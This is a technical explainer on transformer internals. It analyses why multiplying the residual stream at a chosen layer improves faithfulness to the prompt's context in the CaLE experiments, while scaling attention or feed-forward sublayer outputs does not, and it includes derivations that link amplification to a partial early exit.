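# Why scaling or editing attention and feed-forward sublayers can fail where residual-stream interventions succeed

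## The transformer block and the places where one can intervene

A transformer language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer to a running vector called the residual stream. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying this vector by a constant at a well-chosen layer improved a model's answers, while multiplying the output of either sublayer brought little gain or made the answers worse.

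The result seems odd at first because the residual stream is just the sum of the initial token vectors and the sublayers' outputs, so one might expect that if amplifying the sum helps, amplifying one of its parts would help a little too. Any explanation depends on architectural details that short accounts of transformers often omit, especially where the model rescales its vectors.

### One layer in equations

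The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, also called its hidden state. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) uses Pythia-410M in its experiments, a small open model in which each vector has 1,024 entries and passes through 24 layers. In large models, the vector can have tens of thousands of entries.

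Write $h$ for the stream of one token as it enters a layer. In the common design known as pre-norm, the layer does the following:

$$a = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

$$m = \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{norm}(h + a))$$

$$h' = h + a + m$$

Here $a$ is the attention output, $m$ is the feed-forward output, $h'$ is the stream that the next layer receives, and norm rescales a vector to a standard length. The notation leaves out the normalised streams of earlier tokens, which attention also takes as input. The feed-forward layer works on $h + a$, so a change to $a$ also changes $m$ within the same layer.

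Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this picture its current vocabulary. Sublayers "read" from the stream and "write" to it by addition, and the stream itself does no processing. Applying the layer equations $N$ times gives

$$h_N = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{N} (a_l + m_l),$$

the initial token vector plus every update since. An update stays in the sum unless a later component writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward neurons do exactly that.

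Attention is the part of the model that moves information between tokens. The sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel, 16 per layer in Pythia-410M, and its output is the sum of theirs. For token $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the token's normalised stream and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ from each token $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison yields one score per token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which leaves positive weights that add up to 1. With these weights the head averages what it copies from each token:

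$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{head output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \mathrm{norm}(h_j)\, W_V W_O$$

The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, and this separation makes the phrase "scaling attention" ambiguous.

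The feed-forward layer, often called the MLP, handles each token on its own. It multiplies the normalised $h + a$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, passes each of the resulting numbers through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. The numbers in the middle are the neuron activations, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are entries in the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the output as a sum over neurons,

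$$m = \sum_u n_u w_u,$$

where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is a fixed vector, one row of $W_{\text{out}}$. Only the activations vary with the input, which is what invites the comparison of feed-forward layers with a key-value store of knowledge.

### What normalisation removes

Most current models use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among them.

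*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it beside the older LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries before it rescales them. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. It divides a vector $x$ by the root mean square of its $d$ entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

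With gains of 1, RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, about 3.54, and outputs (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) has a root mean square of about 35.4 and gives the same output. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019), which introduced the method, derives this from the identity $\mathrm{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, which makes any positive constant $\alpha$ cancel. The constant also cancels in LayerNorm. Adding a vector $v$ to the input $h$, however, generally changes the output.

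Interpretability papers often leave the norms out of their equations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for changing models from the inside, omits them to keep the additive structure easy to see. Elhage and colleagues omit them because a norm can be folded into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. The omission is harmless for many purposes, but not for studying what happens when activations are multiplied by a constant, because the result depends on that variable scaling.

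Pre-norm normalises only the copy that a sublayer reads and leaves the stream unnormalised. The original transformer normalised after each addition, replacing the stream with $\mathrm{norm}(h + a)$, which kept the stream's size roughly constant. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked both designs during training and found that the variance of the pre-norm stream came to grow exponentially with depth. An update of fixed length therefore changes the stream's direction less in a late layer than in an early one.

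### From the stream to a prediction

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, and a softmax turns them into next-token probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{norm}(h_N)\, W_U)$$

*GeoNorm* (2026) points out that dividing the stream by a scalar just before the final norm has no effect on the output. Amplifying the stream after the last layer would therefore do nothing, so amplification at an earlier layer can affect the output only through the layers that follow.

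The logit lens applies the same final step to an intermediate layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as decoding hidden states straight into the vocabulary, and *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) writes it as the ordinary computation with every later update deleted:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{norm}(h_l)\, W_U$$

The lens gives a provisional prediction for each layer. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a prompt whose text supports the answer "Google". The lens ranks "Google" first at layer 26, but the model's final answer is "Apple".

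Logit lens readings need some caution. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, partly because layers may represent the same feature differently. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing interpretable appears before layer 21. Finding information in an activation also doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make this point about probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. It applies equally to the logit lens, so one has to change an activation to find out what it does.

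### Sites and operations

Every intervention combines a site with an operation. The comparison by Yuan and colleagues involves three sites: the attention output $a$, the feed-forward output $m$, and the stream $h'$ after the block. Zhang and colleagues also list finer ones, including the stream between the two sublayers, the output of a single head and the activation of a single neuron. The main operations are these, with $x$ standing for the activation at the chosen site:

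| Operation | Change | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | $x \to \alpha x$ | Strengthen or weaken a contribution |
| Add a vector | $x \to x + v$ | Steer behaviour in a chosen direction |
| Remove | $x \to 0$, or $x \to$ an average over other inputs | Test whether the model needs the component |
| Replace | $x \to$ the value of $x$ in another run | Locate the information behind an answer |
| Edit weights | $W \to W + \Delta W$ | Change behaviour on all later inputs |

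The first four operations alter a particular run without changing the model. A weight edit persists and affects prompts unrelated to the one that motivated it.

Removing a component by setting its activation to zero gives later layers an input they may never have received in training, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can undermine conclusions about what the component does. Adding noise carries the same risk. Using an average over other inputs in place of the activation keeps its typical part and discards what was specific to the prompt. Replacement, or activation patching, inserts a value from a single other run. A researcher can patch from an altered prompt into the original to see what breaks the answer, or from the original into the altered prompt to see what restores it.

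In all these cases the later layers recompute their outputs from the changed stream, so the measured effect includes the changes in those outputs. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which later components partly compensate for a missing one, a phenomenon called self-repair. Removing a sublayer can therefore have a small effect even if that sublayer was contributing to the model's output.

Experiments also differ in which layers and token positions they intervene on. Yuan and colleagues amplify at one layer at a time. Nishikawa and colleagues suppress the attention output from a chosen layer onwards, either at every token position or at every position except the final one, where the model produces its next token. Both studies intervene on the attention output, but their results are not directly comparable.

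### What "intervening on attention" can mean

If an attention head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, softmax turns these into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Tripling the head's *output* keeps these weights and triples the length of the vector added to the residual stream. Tripling the *scores* to 6 and 3 changes the weights to about 0.95 and 0.05. The head then copies almost entirely from one token, but its output is still a weighted average, so it doesn't generally get larger. Because the two operations have different effects, an experiment on one provides little evidence about the other.

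Editing the weights sometimes has the same effect as scaling activations. In a model without bias terms, tripling $W_O$ is equivalent to tripling the attention output, and tripling $W_Q$ is equivalent to tripling the attention scores. But most weight edits are not uniform multiplications, and they change what a head copies or where it attends on every prompt.

Researchers can also alter the attention weights after the softmax. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), which studies how models choose between a remembered fact and a contradictory statement in the prompt, uses the term "attention modification" for changing a few entries in the attention matrix. This adjusts particular links between tokens, whereas multiplying the sublayer's whole output by one factor scales every link, useful or not.

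### Architectural variants

Some models run the two sublayers side by side. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that the Pythia family does this, with the feed-forward layer reading the stream as it was before attention:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h)) + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

In a block that runs its attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel, scaling the attention output cannot affect the feed-forward sublayer of the same block. The change first reaches another sublayer in the next block.

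Many recent models also use gated feed-forward layers, the best known being SwiGLU. A third matrix produces a second set of numbers, and the layer multiplies the two sets entry by entry before applying $W_{\text{out}}$. Each neuron activation is then a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, so doubling the layer's input after the norm can roughly quadruple an activation, while doubling the layer's output only doubles what the layer adds to the residual stream.

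A further variant places a second norm on the output of each sublayer, before the addition. Kim and colleagues call the arrangement Peri-LN, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) names Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as models that use it. For the attention half of a Gemma 2 layer, *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to

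$$h + \mathrm{norm}(\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(h))).$$

In these models, multiplying the raw attention output by a constant has no effect because the second norm cancels the constant. The constant reaches the residual stream in full only if it is applied after that norm.

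## An experiment that amplified hidden states, attention and feed-forward layers

Many applications retrieve a document and put it in the prompt so that the model can answer from it. This fails when the model answers from its parametric knowledge (what it recalls from its weights) instead. Yuan and colleagues tried to make answers more faithful to the supplied text. In their "Google" example, the prompt contains a statement that Google developed the Apple A5 chip, followed by a question about who created it, so the faithful answer, Google, is false.

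Context-aware Layer Enhancement (CaLE) strengthens the residual stream at a layer where the answer from the text is still easy to read. The paper is mostly about this method and compares the residual stream with the attention and feed-forward sublayers only in a short ablation study at the end of its experiments.

### Where the answer is easiest to read

CaLE starts from a measure of how easily a decoder can recover the answer from the stream at each depth. The measure is V-usable information, where V stands for a family of permitted decoders. For the stream $h_l$ after layer $l$ and the correct answer $Y$,

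$$I_V(h_l \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid h_l), \qquad H_V(Y \mid h_l) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[h_l](Y)\right].$$

The first term is the average surprise at the correct answer when the best decoder in the family has no input, and the second is the average surprise when it has access to the stream. Shannon's mutual information puts no limit on the decoder, so processing a signal can never increase it. Processing can increase usable information, because it may turn an answer that is present but hard to extract into one that a simple decoder can read.

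Yuan and colleagues use only one decoder, the logit lens followed by a softmax, so there is nothing to optimise. Because the first term is also the same at every layer, the measure reduces to the average log-probability that the logit lens gives to the answer. An answer with probability 0.5 scores −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 scores −4.6.

They computed this score for six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, five from the Llama family plus Mistral-7B. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. One prompt contains a statement that Danielle Darrieux is a native French speaker, followed by a question about her mother tongue. The score typically rises over several consecutive layers and then flattens or falls. In the Llama models, it is generally higher at some intermediate layers than at the last one.

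This analysis used only prompts that the models answered correctly, so the falling curves show that a correct answer became less probable, not that the model lost it. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) provide better evidence of lost answers in *CoRect*. They tracked the rank of the correct answer through the layers in 500 cases where the prompt conflicted with the model's memory. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. It lost first place in the later layers in 154 of these cases and kept it until the last step in the other 128. The 282 cases include answers that ranked first at only one layer, and Ma and colleagues accept that some changes of rank may be legitimate reasoning steps.

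Middle layers also do well at text embedding. *Layer by Layer* reports that representations from intermediate layers often outperformed those from the last layer in experiments on 32 embedding tasks. This is only indirect support, because producing a useful embedding is different from predicting the correct next token.

### Two ways to strengthen a layer

The simpler version of CaLE multiplies the stream at the chosen layer by a constant:

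$$h_l' = \alpha h_l.$$

The other version leaves layer $l$ alone and adds its stream again after each of the next $n$ layers:

$$h_k' = h_k + h_l, \qquad l+1 \le k \le l+n.$$

After those $n$ layers, the stream contains $n+1$ copies of $h_l$, plus the layers' updates. On CounterFact, Yuan and colleagues set α to 5 and $n$ to 3, which gives five copies with amplification and four with re-adding. On the other datasets, they set α to 3 and $n$ to 1, which gives three copies and two, respectively. The methods are similar, but amplification enlarges the stream before layer $l+1$ computes its updates, whereas re-adding adds the copies later, so that layer still works from the ordinary stream.

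Amplification worked as intended on the paper's own measure, turning the late decline in usable information into a rise in three Llama models. The paper also offers a proof that the uncertainty about the answer goes to zero as α grows, provided the answer already ranks first at the chosen layer. But the proof leaves out the final norm, which keeps the logits bounded.

### Choosing the layer

With labelled data, Yuan and colleagues chose which layer to amplify by trying each candidate in turn, measuring accuracy on 500 validation examples and keeping the best. They repeated the sampling 20 times and found that 500 examples were enough to make the choice stable.

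Without labels, they look for the layer at which the supplied text makes the most difference. For a question $q$ and a context $c$, they compute

$$\mathrm{KL}_c(l) = \mathrm{KL}\left[P(h_l \mid q, c) \,\|\, P(h_l \mid q)\right],$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. They average it over the data and select the layer with the highest value. Their derivation makes the divergence part of an upper bound on usable information, which by itself guarantees little. They acknowledge this, and rest the choice on the observation that the two quantities rise and fall together across layers.

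On CounterFact, both procedures select layer 25 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 23 in Llama3.2-3B. In Llama3.1-8B, the labelled search selects layer 23 and the divergence selects layer 26. Amplifying layer 26 instead of layer 23 lowers accuracy by 1.23 points. The divergence also separates facts that the model knows from facts that it doesn't. In Llama2-7B, the gap between the two groups is 0.05 at layer 15, 1.30 at layer 25 and 0.15 at layer 32.

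### Results when the model lacks the fact

The main experiment on CounterFact compares CaLE with two alternatives. Early exit stops at the layer with the best accuracy and reads the answer there. IRCAN reweights individual neurons that respond to the context. The scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference:

| Model | Unmodified | Early exit | IRCAN | CaLE, re-adding | CaLE, amplification |
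|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 54.32 | 70.76 | 71.15 | 74.86 | 74.98 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.72 | 67.52 | 65.57 | 71.06 | 73.91 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 57.67 | 71.91 | 76.61 | 76.81 | 79.21 |

Early exit, which discards the later layers and amplifies nothing, produces 16.4 of the 20.7 points that amplification gains in Llama2-7B. In the other two models, it produces between three-fifths and two-thirds of amplification's gain. This suggests that amplification helps largely by reducing the relative weight of what the later layers add.

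This can't be the full explanation, however. Yuan and colleagues split the data by whether a model could answer without the context. On the facts that Llama2-7B already knew, early exit lowered the score from 90.90 to 86.86, while amplification raised it slightly, to 91.30. The later layers evidently help with these questions, and amplification preserves that help. Nearly all of amplification's benefit came from the facts that the model didn't know, where it raised the score from 42.53 to 69.62.

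In this experiment, an "unknown" item is a true statement from CounterFact that the model couldn't complete unaided. CounterFact also contains false versions of its facts, which other researchers use to create conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. Yuan and colleagues left these out, so their experiment doesn't test such conflicts.

CaLE also combines with methods that adjust the output probabilities. One such method, context-aware decoding, computes the logits with and without the supplied text and exaggerates the difference. It alone raised Llama2-7B's score from 54.32 to 63.67, and adding amplification raised it to 75.66. Yuan and colleagues describe the two kinds of method as independent and complementary. The scores support "complementary" better than "independent", since amplification adds 20.7 points to ordinary decoding but only 12.0 to context-aware decoding.

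### Results when the prompt contradicts the model

To test knowledge conflicts, they used NQ-Swap. Its creators took questions that people had typed into Google, found a document supporting each answer, and replaced the answer in the document with a random name or other entity. A model that is faithful to the document should give the replacement.

| Model | Unmodified | IRCAN | Amplification, layer chosen without labels | Amplification, layer chosen with labels |
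|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 53.73 | 58.32 | 58.78 (layer 26) | 63.83 (layer 15) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.52 | 59.43 | 53.63 (layer 23) | 60.52 (layer 19) |
| Mistral-7B | 49.13 | 58.02 | 53.38 (layer 25) | 58.58 (layer 15) |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.27 | 65.01 | 52.33 (layer 25) | 63.03 (layer 29) |

Amplification raised every model's score, by 9 to 16 points when labels guided the choice of layer. The gains were much smaller on the original questions with unaltered documents, where Llama2-7B went from 75.84 to 78.19. But the advantage over IRCAN is less clear than on CounterFact. IRCAN scored higher on Gemma2-9B, and on three of the four models it beat amplification at the layer chosen without labels. (IRCAN itself uses labelled data, so that second comparison is somewhat unfair to CaLE.)

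On NQ-Swap, the layer with the largest divergence is often not close to the best one to amplify. In Llama2-7B, amplifying layer 15 gained twice as much as amplifying layer 26, and Mistral-7B shows a similar pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that amplification works by boosting the residual stream where the context has affected it most. Perhaps an intervention against a competing memory has to come before later layers retrieve that memory. Yuan and colleagues don't investigate this, and observe only that the selected layers are mostly in the middle and later parts of the models.

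### Scaling the sublayers instead

Yuan and colleagues compared the sites using Llama2-7B and CounterFact. They multiplied the residual stream, the attention component or the feed-forward component by a constant α, one layer at a time. They tried α = 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 16. The unmodified baseline (α = 1) scored 54.32.

Amplifying the residual stream made the answers worse in the early layers and better in the deep layers, where α between 4 and 6 worked best. The exact factor mattered little around layers 20 to 25, where the paper describes the curves for all values of α as converging near 70%. That can't include α = 1, which by definition leaves the score at the baseline. The paper's suggested explanation, that deep layers respond well because of a role in "high-level feature integration", is a guess.

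Scaling either sublayer made the score fluctuate from layer to layer. It rose at most slightly above the baseline and fell below it at some layers. Yuan and colleagues conclude that these components "do not benefit from amplification in the same way as hidden states". This wording doesn't rule out small gains at particular layers. They plot the comparison without giving a table of scores, and they don't examine whether any of the small improvements would hold on new data.

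Yuan and colleagues also write in the caption to these curves that amplification "would damage the parameters space". Taken literally, this is wrong, because scaling an activation doesn't change the model's parameters. The curves show a change in accuracy, but not what was damaged.

### The explanation they offer

Yuan and colleagues describe attention as "finely controlled for inference tasks" and propose that "further amplification may disrupt the delicate balance, leading to noise amplification". They write that the feed-forward layer is "generally responsible for storing knowledge", so multiplying its whole output would strengthen all the stored knowledge in proportion, "which may effectively render the amplification meaningless".

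They proposed both explanations after seeing the results and tested neither. They cite earlier studies of attention and feed-forward layers as support, but none of their own measurements shows noise growing, a balance failing or stored facts strengthening together. Several other explanations would also fit the same curves.

The attention half is also vague about what is in balance. Scaling the sublayer's output does not change its own attention weights, so any balance it upsets must be either between that output and the rest of the stream or one that later layers depend on. Neither possibility requires attention to be more finely tuned than any other component.

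The feed-forward half of the argument has a more specific problem. A proportional increase is meaningless only if everything else in the stream increases by the same proportion. Here the rest of the stream stays the same size, so multiplying one feed-forward output by 5 gives that layer five times its former weight relative to the stream it joins. This would probably change the answers, quite possibly for the worse. The argument could explain a flat curve, but it doesn't explain the reported losses.

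Ma and colleagues propose that attention brings in evidence from the prompt and certain deep feed-forward layers then overwrite it with memorised answers. Amplifying such a layer would further suppress the correct answer, which fits the losses better than the idea of a meaningless increase does. Their account also predicts that weakening the layer should help. Yuan and colleagues included α = 0.5 in their sweep but don't discuss it separately, and halving a single layer may be too little to matter if several layers have the same effect.

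Ma and colleagues did build a method on this account. They first infer a likely answer token from the prompt. Let $w$ be that token's column in the output matrix. If a feed-forward output $m$ has a negative product with $w$, it lowers the token's score, and the method adds

$$-\alpha \, \frac{m \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \, w.$$

With α = 1 this cancels the opposing part of the output and leaves the rest unchanged. On NQ-Swap the method raised the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B's score from 60.67 to 79.32, which shows that changing a feed-forward output can help when the change is made along a specific direction. The result doesn't show that the feed-forward layer is the best place to intervene, because context-aware decoding, which changes only the output probabilities, reached 80.10 on the same test. The method's criterion for harmful layers applies only to feed-forward outputs, so it can't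 be used to determine whether attention outputs sometimes oppose the correct answer too.

### How far the comparison reaches

The ranking of the three sites is based on one model and one dataset. Yuan and colleagues tested amplifying the stream in five models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B, but compared it with sublayer scaling only in Llama2-7B. The comparison used CounterFact with true statements, so it did not test the conflicts that motivated the method. In Llama2-7B, the best layer for NQ-Swap was 15, well before the layers where stream scaling did best on CounterFact, and we cannot infer from the published curves how scaling a sublayer at layer 15 would affect a conflict.

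The experiment also changed only one layer at a time, so it can't detect an effect that requires several attention or feed-forward sublayers to change together. It multiplied each component as a whole, and Yuan and colleagues note in their limitations that they did not explore other interventions on the sublayers or selective changes within layers. The negative result therefore applies to uniform scaling and provides little evidence about whether attention or feed-forward layers are good places to intervene by other means.

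The experiment used the same values of α at every site, but α fixes only the ratio between the new activation and the old one. Multiplying by 5 adds four copies of the original activation. Four copies of the accumulated stream can be a far larger change than four copies of one sublayer's update, and the two changes point in different directions. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the site from the effects of size and direction.

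Some details needed to replicate the experiment are missing. The equations define the attention and feed-forward terms as sublayer outputs, which suggests that α multiplies each output before it is added to the stream, but the comparison is described only as amplifying different "components". The equations also have no index for token position. This matters because scaling the stream at every token changes the keys and values that later attention layers compute from the prompt, while scaling it only at the final token leaves those of earlier tokens unchanged. For an answer several tokens long, anyone replicating the experiment would also have to decide whether to repeat the intervention at each step. The version that Yuan and colleagues published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025 has the same results as the April preprint and doesn't clarify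 these points. Neither version links to code.

The choice of model matters for a replication too. In Gemma 2, which has a second norm, multiplying before that norm could give a different result from multiplying after it, even though the two sound like the same procedure.

The comparison still appears to rest on this single experiment. Ma and colleagues did not multiply whole sublayers by a constant, and their work is not a replication of CaLE.

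## What scaling and adding do at each site, in algebra

Multiplying the residual stream by α after some layer of a pre-norm model gives the same output as leaving the stream alone and dividing every later attention and feed-forward output by α. Amplifying the stream therefore amounts to scaling down the later sublayers. Yuan and colleagues thus compared two quite different changes, turning down all the later sublayers together and turning up one sublayer by itself.

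### Why amplifying the stream shrinks later updates

Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this result in *u-μP* while trying to give every activation a standard size at the start of training, so that models could train with 8-bit numbers. The growing residual stream of pre-norm models was an obstacle. Their solution relies on the norm at the entrance of each sublayer, which makes the sublayer zero-homogeneous, meaning its output is the same for $x$ and $\lambda x$ for any positive $\lambda$. One can therefore remove a multiplier on the initial token vectors by dividing every later update by it. Neither they nor Yuan and colleagues apply the argument to an intermediate layer of a trained model, so the derivation below is not theirs, although each step is elementary.

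Let $x_0 = h_l$ be the stream after layer $l$, and number the sublayers that follow it from 1 to $K$. Write $f_j$ for whatever sublayer $j$ does to its normalised input. The ordinary model computes

$$x_j = x_{j-1} + f_j(\mathrm{norm}(x_{j-1})).$$

The amplified model starts from $\alpha x_0$ instead. Call its streams $y_j$:

$$y_0 = \alpha x_0, \qquad y_j = y_{j-1} + f_j(\mathrm{norm}(y_{j-1})).$$

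Now divide both equations by α and write $z_j$ for $y_j / \alpha$:

$$z_0 = x_0, \qquad z_j = z_{j-1} + \frac{1}{\alpha} f_j(\mathrm{norm}(\alpha z_{j-1})) = z_{j-1} + \frac{1}{\alpha} f_j(\mathrm{norm}(z_{j-1})).$$

The last step uses $\mathrm{norm}(\alpha z) = \mathrm{norm}(z)$. So $z_j$ is the stream of a model that starts from the ordinary $h_l$ and divides every later update by α. The two models' last streams differ in length, but their logits are equal because the final norm removes that difference: $\mathrm{norm}(y_K) = \mathrm{norm}(\alpha z_K) = \mathrm{norm}(z_K)$.

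Attention also takes in the streams of earlier tokens, but the proof still holds because the norm treats each token separately. (Zhang and Sennrich list LayerNorm and RMSNorm, but not BatchNorm, as invariant to rescaling a single input.) The proof works even if every token has its own α. Amplifying only the final token shrinks only that token's later updates, while amplifying all tokens also shrinks the later updates to the prompt's tokens, from which later attention heads copy.

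The derivation doesn't depend on what happens inside $f_j$, so it covers bias terms, gated feed-forward layers and the extra output norms of Gemma 2. It also covers parallel blocks if their two sublayers are counted as a single update. It doesn't cover the original post-norm transformer, whose sublayers read the stream without normalising it first. In practice, the result is also slightly inexact because LayerNorm adds a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, and this constant doesn't scale with α. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a value of about $10^{-5}$, which changes the result by a few parts in a million for a stream with variance 1.

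The shrunken updates differ from the original updates divided by α because $f_j$ now takes $z_{j-1}$ as its input instead of $x_{j-1}$. The first attention sublayer after layer $l$ produces the same output as before, since the direction of its input has not changed. The feed-forward layer after it receives $\alpha h_l + a$, in which the attention output $a$ has less relative weight. Yuan and colleagues note this in an appendix, where they describe the information in $a$ as "relatively compressed". Amplification therefore makes the later sublayers' outputs count for less both in the final sum and in the inputs to the sublayers that follow them. If one late layer retrieves a memorised fact and another promotes it to the answer, both effects reduce that fact's influence on the answer.

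In pre-norm models, the size of the stream has little effect on what the next block computes, because each block responds mainly to direction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore describes size as "close to free" in the forward computation. But size does affect how far the block's output then moves the stream, and amplification works through this effect.

CaLE's other version, which adds copies of $h_l$ back after each of the next $n$ layers, works similarly but more gradually. With $n = 3$, layer $l+2$ receives the preceding layer's update at half its usual weight relative to $h_l$. Layer $l+3$ receives earlier updates at a third, and all subsequent layers receive them at a quarter. Yuan and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a particular value of α, here 4. The weights in the final sum do match, but the intermediate layers receive different inputs, so their updates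 differ.

### A gradual early exit

As α grows, the later updates fade and the final stream points more and more in the direction of $h_l$. For this to be true the updates must not grow along with α. *Directional Textual Inversion*, a paper on image generation, supplies the reason: a norm outputs vectors of a fixed, bounded size, and a continuous function has a maximum on such a set (*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) states it for pre-norm blocks in general). Let $B$ be an upper limit on the length of all the later updates added together. Once $\alpha \lVert h_l \rVert$ exceeds $B$, the angle between the final stream and $h_l$ is at most

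$$\arcsin\left(\frac{B}{\alpha \lVert h_l \rVert}\right),$$

so doubling a large α roughly halves the largest possible angle. In the limit,

$$\mathrm{norm}(y_K)\, W_U \to \mathrm{norm}(h_l)\, W_U = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l).$$

With α = 1 the model runs normally, and with a very large α it gives the answer that the logit lens would read at layer $l$. Values in between give something like a partial early exit, in which the later layers still contribute but have less influence. An α below 1 gives the later layers more influence, so halving the stream has the same effect as doubling every later update.

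This accounts for several features of the CaLE experiment. Amplifying an early layer amounts to answering from a layer where the logit lens usually gives no sensible output, so the answers get worse. At the best layers, very large values of α should bring the score close to early exit's 70.76, and Yuan and colleagues describe their curves as converging at 70%. Moderate values of α scored best, as expected if the later layers partly help and partly hurt.

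The agreement is suggestive, but early exit's score comes from only one selected layer. A proper test would compare the score at α = 16 with the logit lens's score at each layer. We also can't tell from the algebra which later updates cause the harm, because amplifying the stream shrinks all of them equally.

### Where the proof of vanishing uncertainty goes wrong

The logit-lens limit conflicts with the CaLE paper's proof that uncertainty about a correct, top-ranked answer vanishes as α grows (Proposition 3.1). Yuan and colleagues write the amplified logits as $\alpha v + u$, where $v = h_l W_U$ comes from the amplified stream and $u$ comes from the later updates. For the correct token $k$, the softmax then gives

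$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_j - v_k) + u_j - u_k}}.$$

Because $v_k$ is the largest entry of $v$, every exponent goes to minus infinity and $p_k$ goes to 1.

A footnote treats $u_j - u_k$ as negligible "since α approaches zero", but in the proposition α approaches infinity. The term is negligible because $u$ stays bounded while $\alpha(v_j - v_k)$ does not. With this small correction, the argument is valid for a model with no final norm.

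Llama and the other models in the experiment do have one. Yuan and colleagues drop it "for analytical simplicity", but here its variable scaling decides the outcome. The final norm divides by the root mean square of the amplified stream, which grows in proportion to α, and this cancels the growth on which the proof depends. For the models as they actually run, the limit is

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} H_{V_f}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l))_k\right] = H_V(Y \mid h_l).$$

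This corrected limit is the uncertainty of the logit lens at layer $l$. It follows from the equivalence above and does not appear in the CaLE paper. If the lens gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, extreme amplification leaves that probability at 0.6 and the uncertainty at about 0.51. Under the proposition, these values would be 1 and 0.

Part of the guarantee still holds. If the correct token ranks strictly first under the logit lens at layer $l$, a large enough α will also make it rank first in the model's output. That is enough for a correct one-token answer under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the top-ranked token. Yuan and colleagues also measured a real rise in usable information after amplification, but their proof doesn't explain it. When moderate amplification does better than both the normal model and the logit lens at layer $l$, the improvement depends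 on what the later layers contribute.

### Scaling one sublayer's output

Suppose instead that α multiplies the attention output of one layer, so that the stream becomes $h + \alpha a$. The same division by α shows that this is equivalent to leaving $a$ as it is and shrinking everything else: the incoming stream, the feed-forward output of the same block, and all the later updates. As α grows, the model's output tends to

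$$\mathrm{norm}(a)\, W_U,$$

which is a prediction read from a single attention output. For a feed-forward output the limit is $\mathrm{norm}(m)\, W_U$. These limits are also derivations and not published findings, and they make the asymmetry between the sites clear. Extreme amplification of the stream leaves everything that the model has accumulated up to layer $l$. Extreme amplification of a sublayer leaves one update out of dozens, and there is little reason to expect a usable answer in it.

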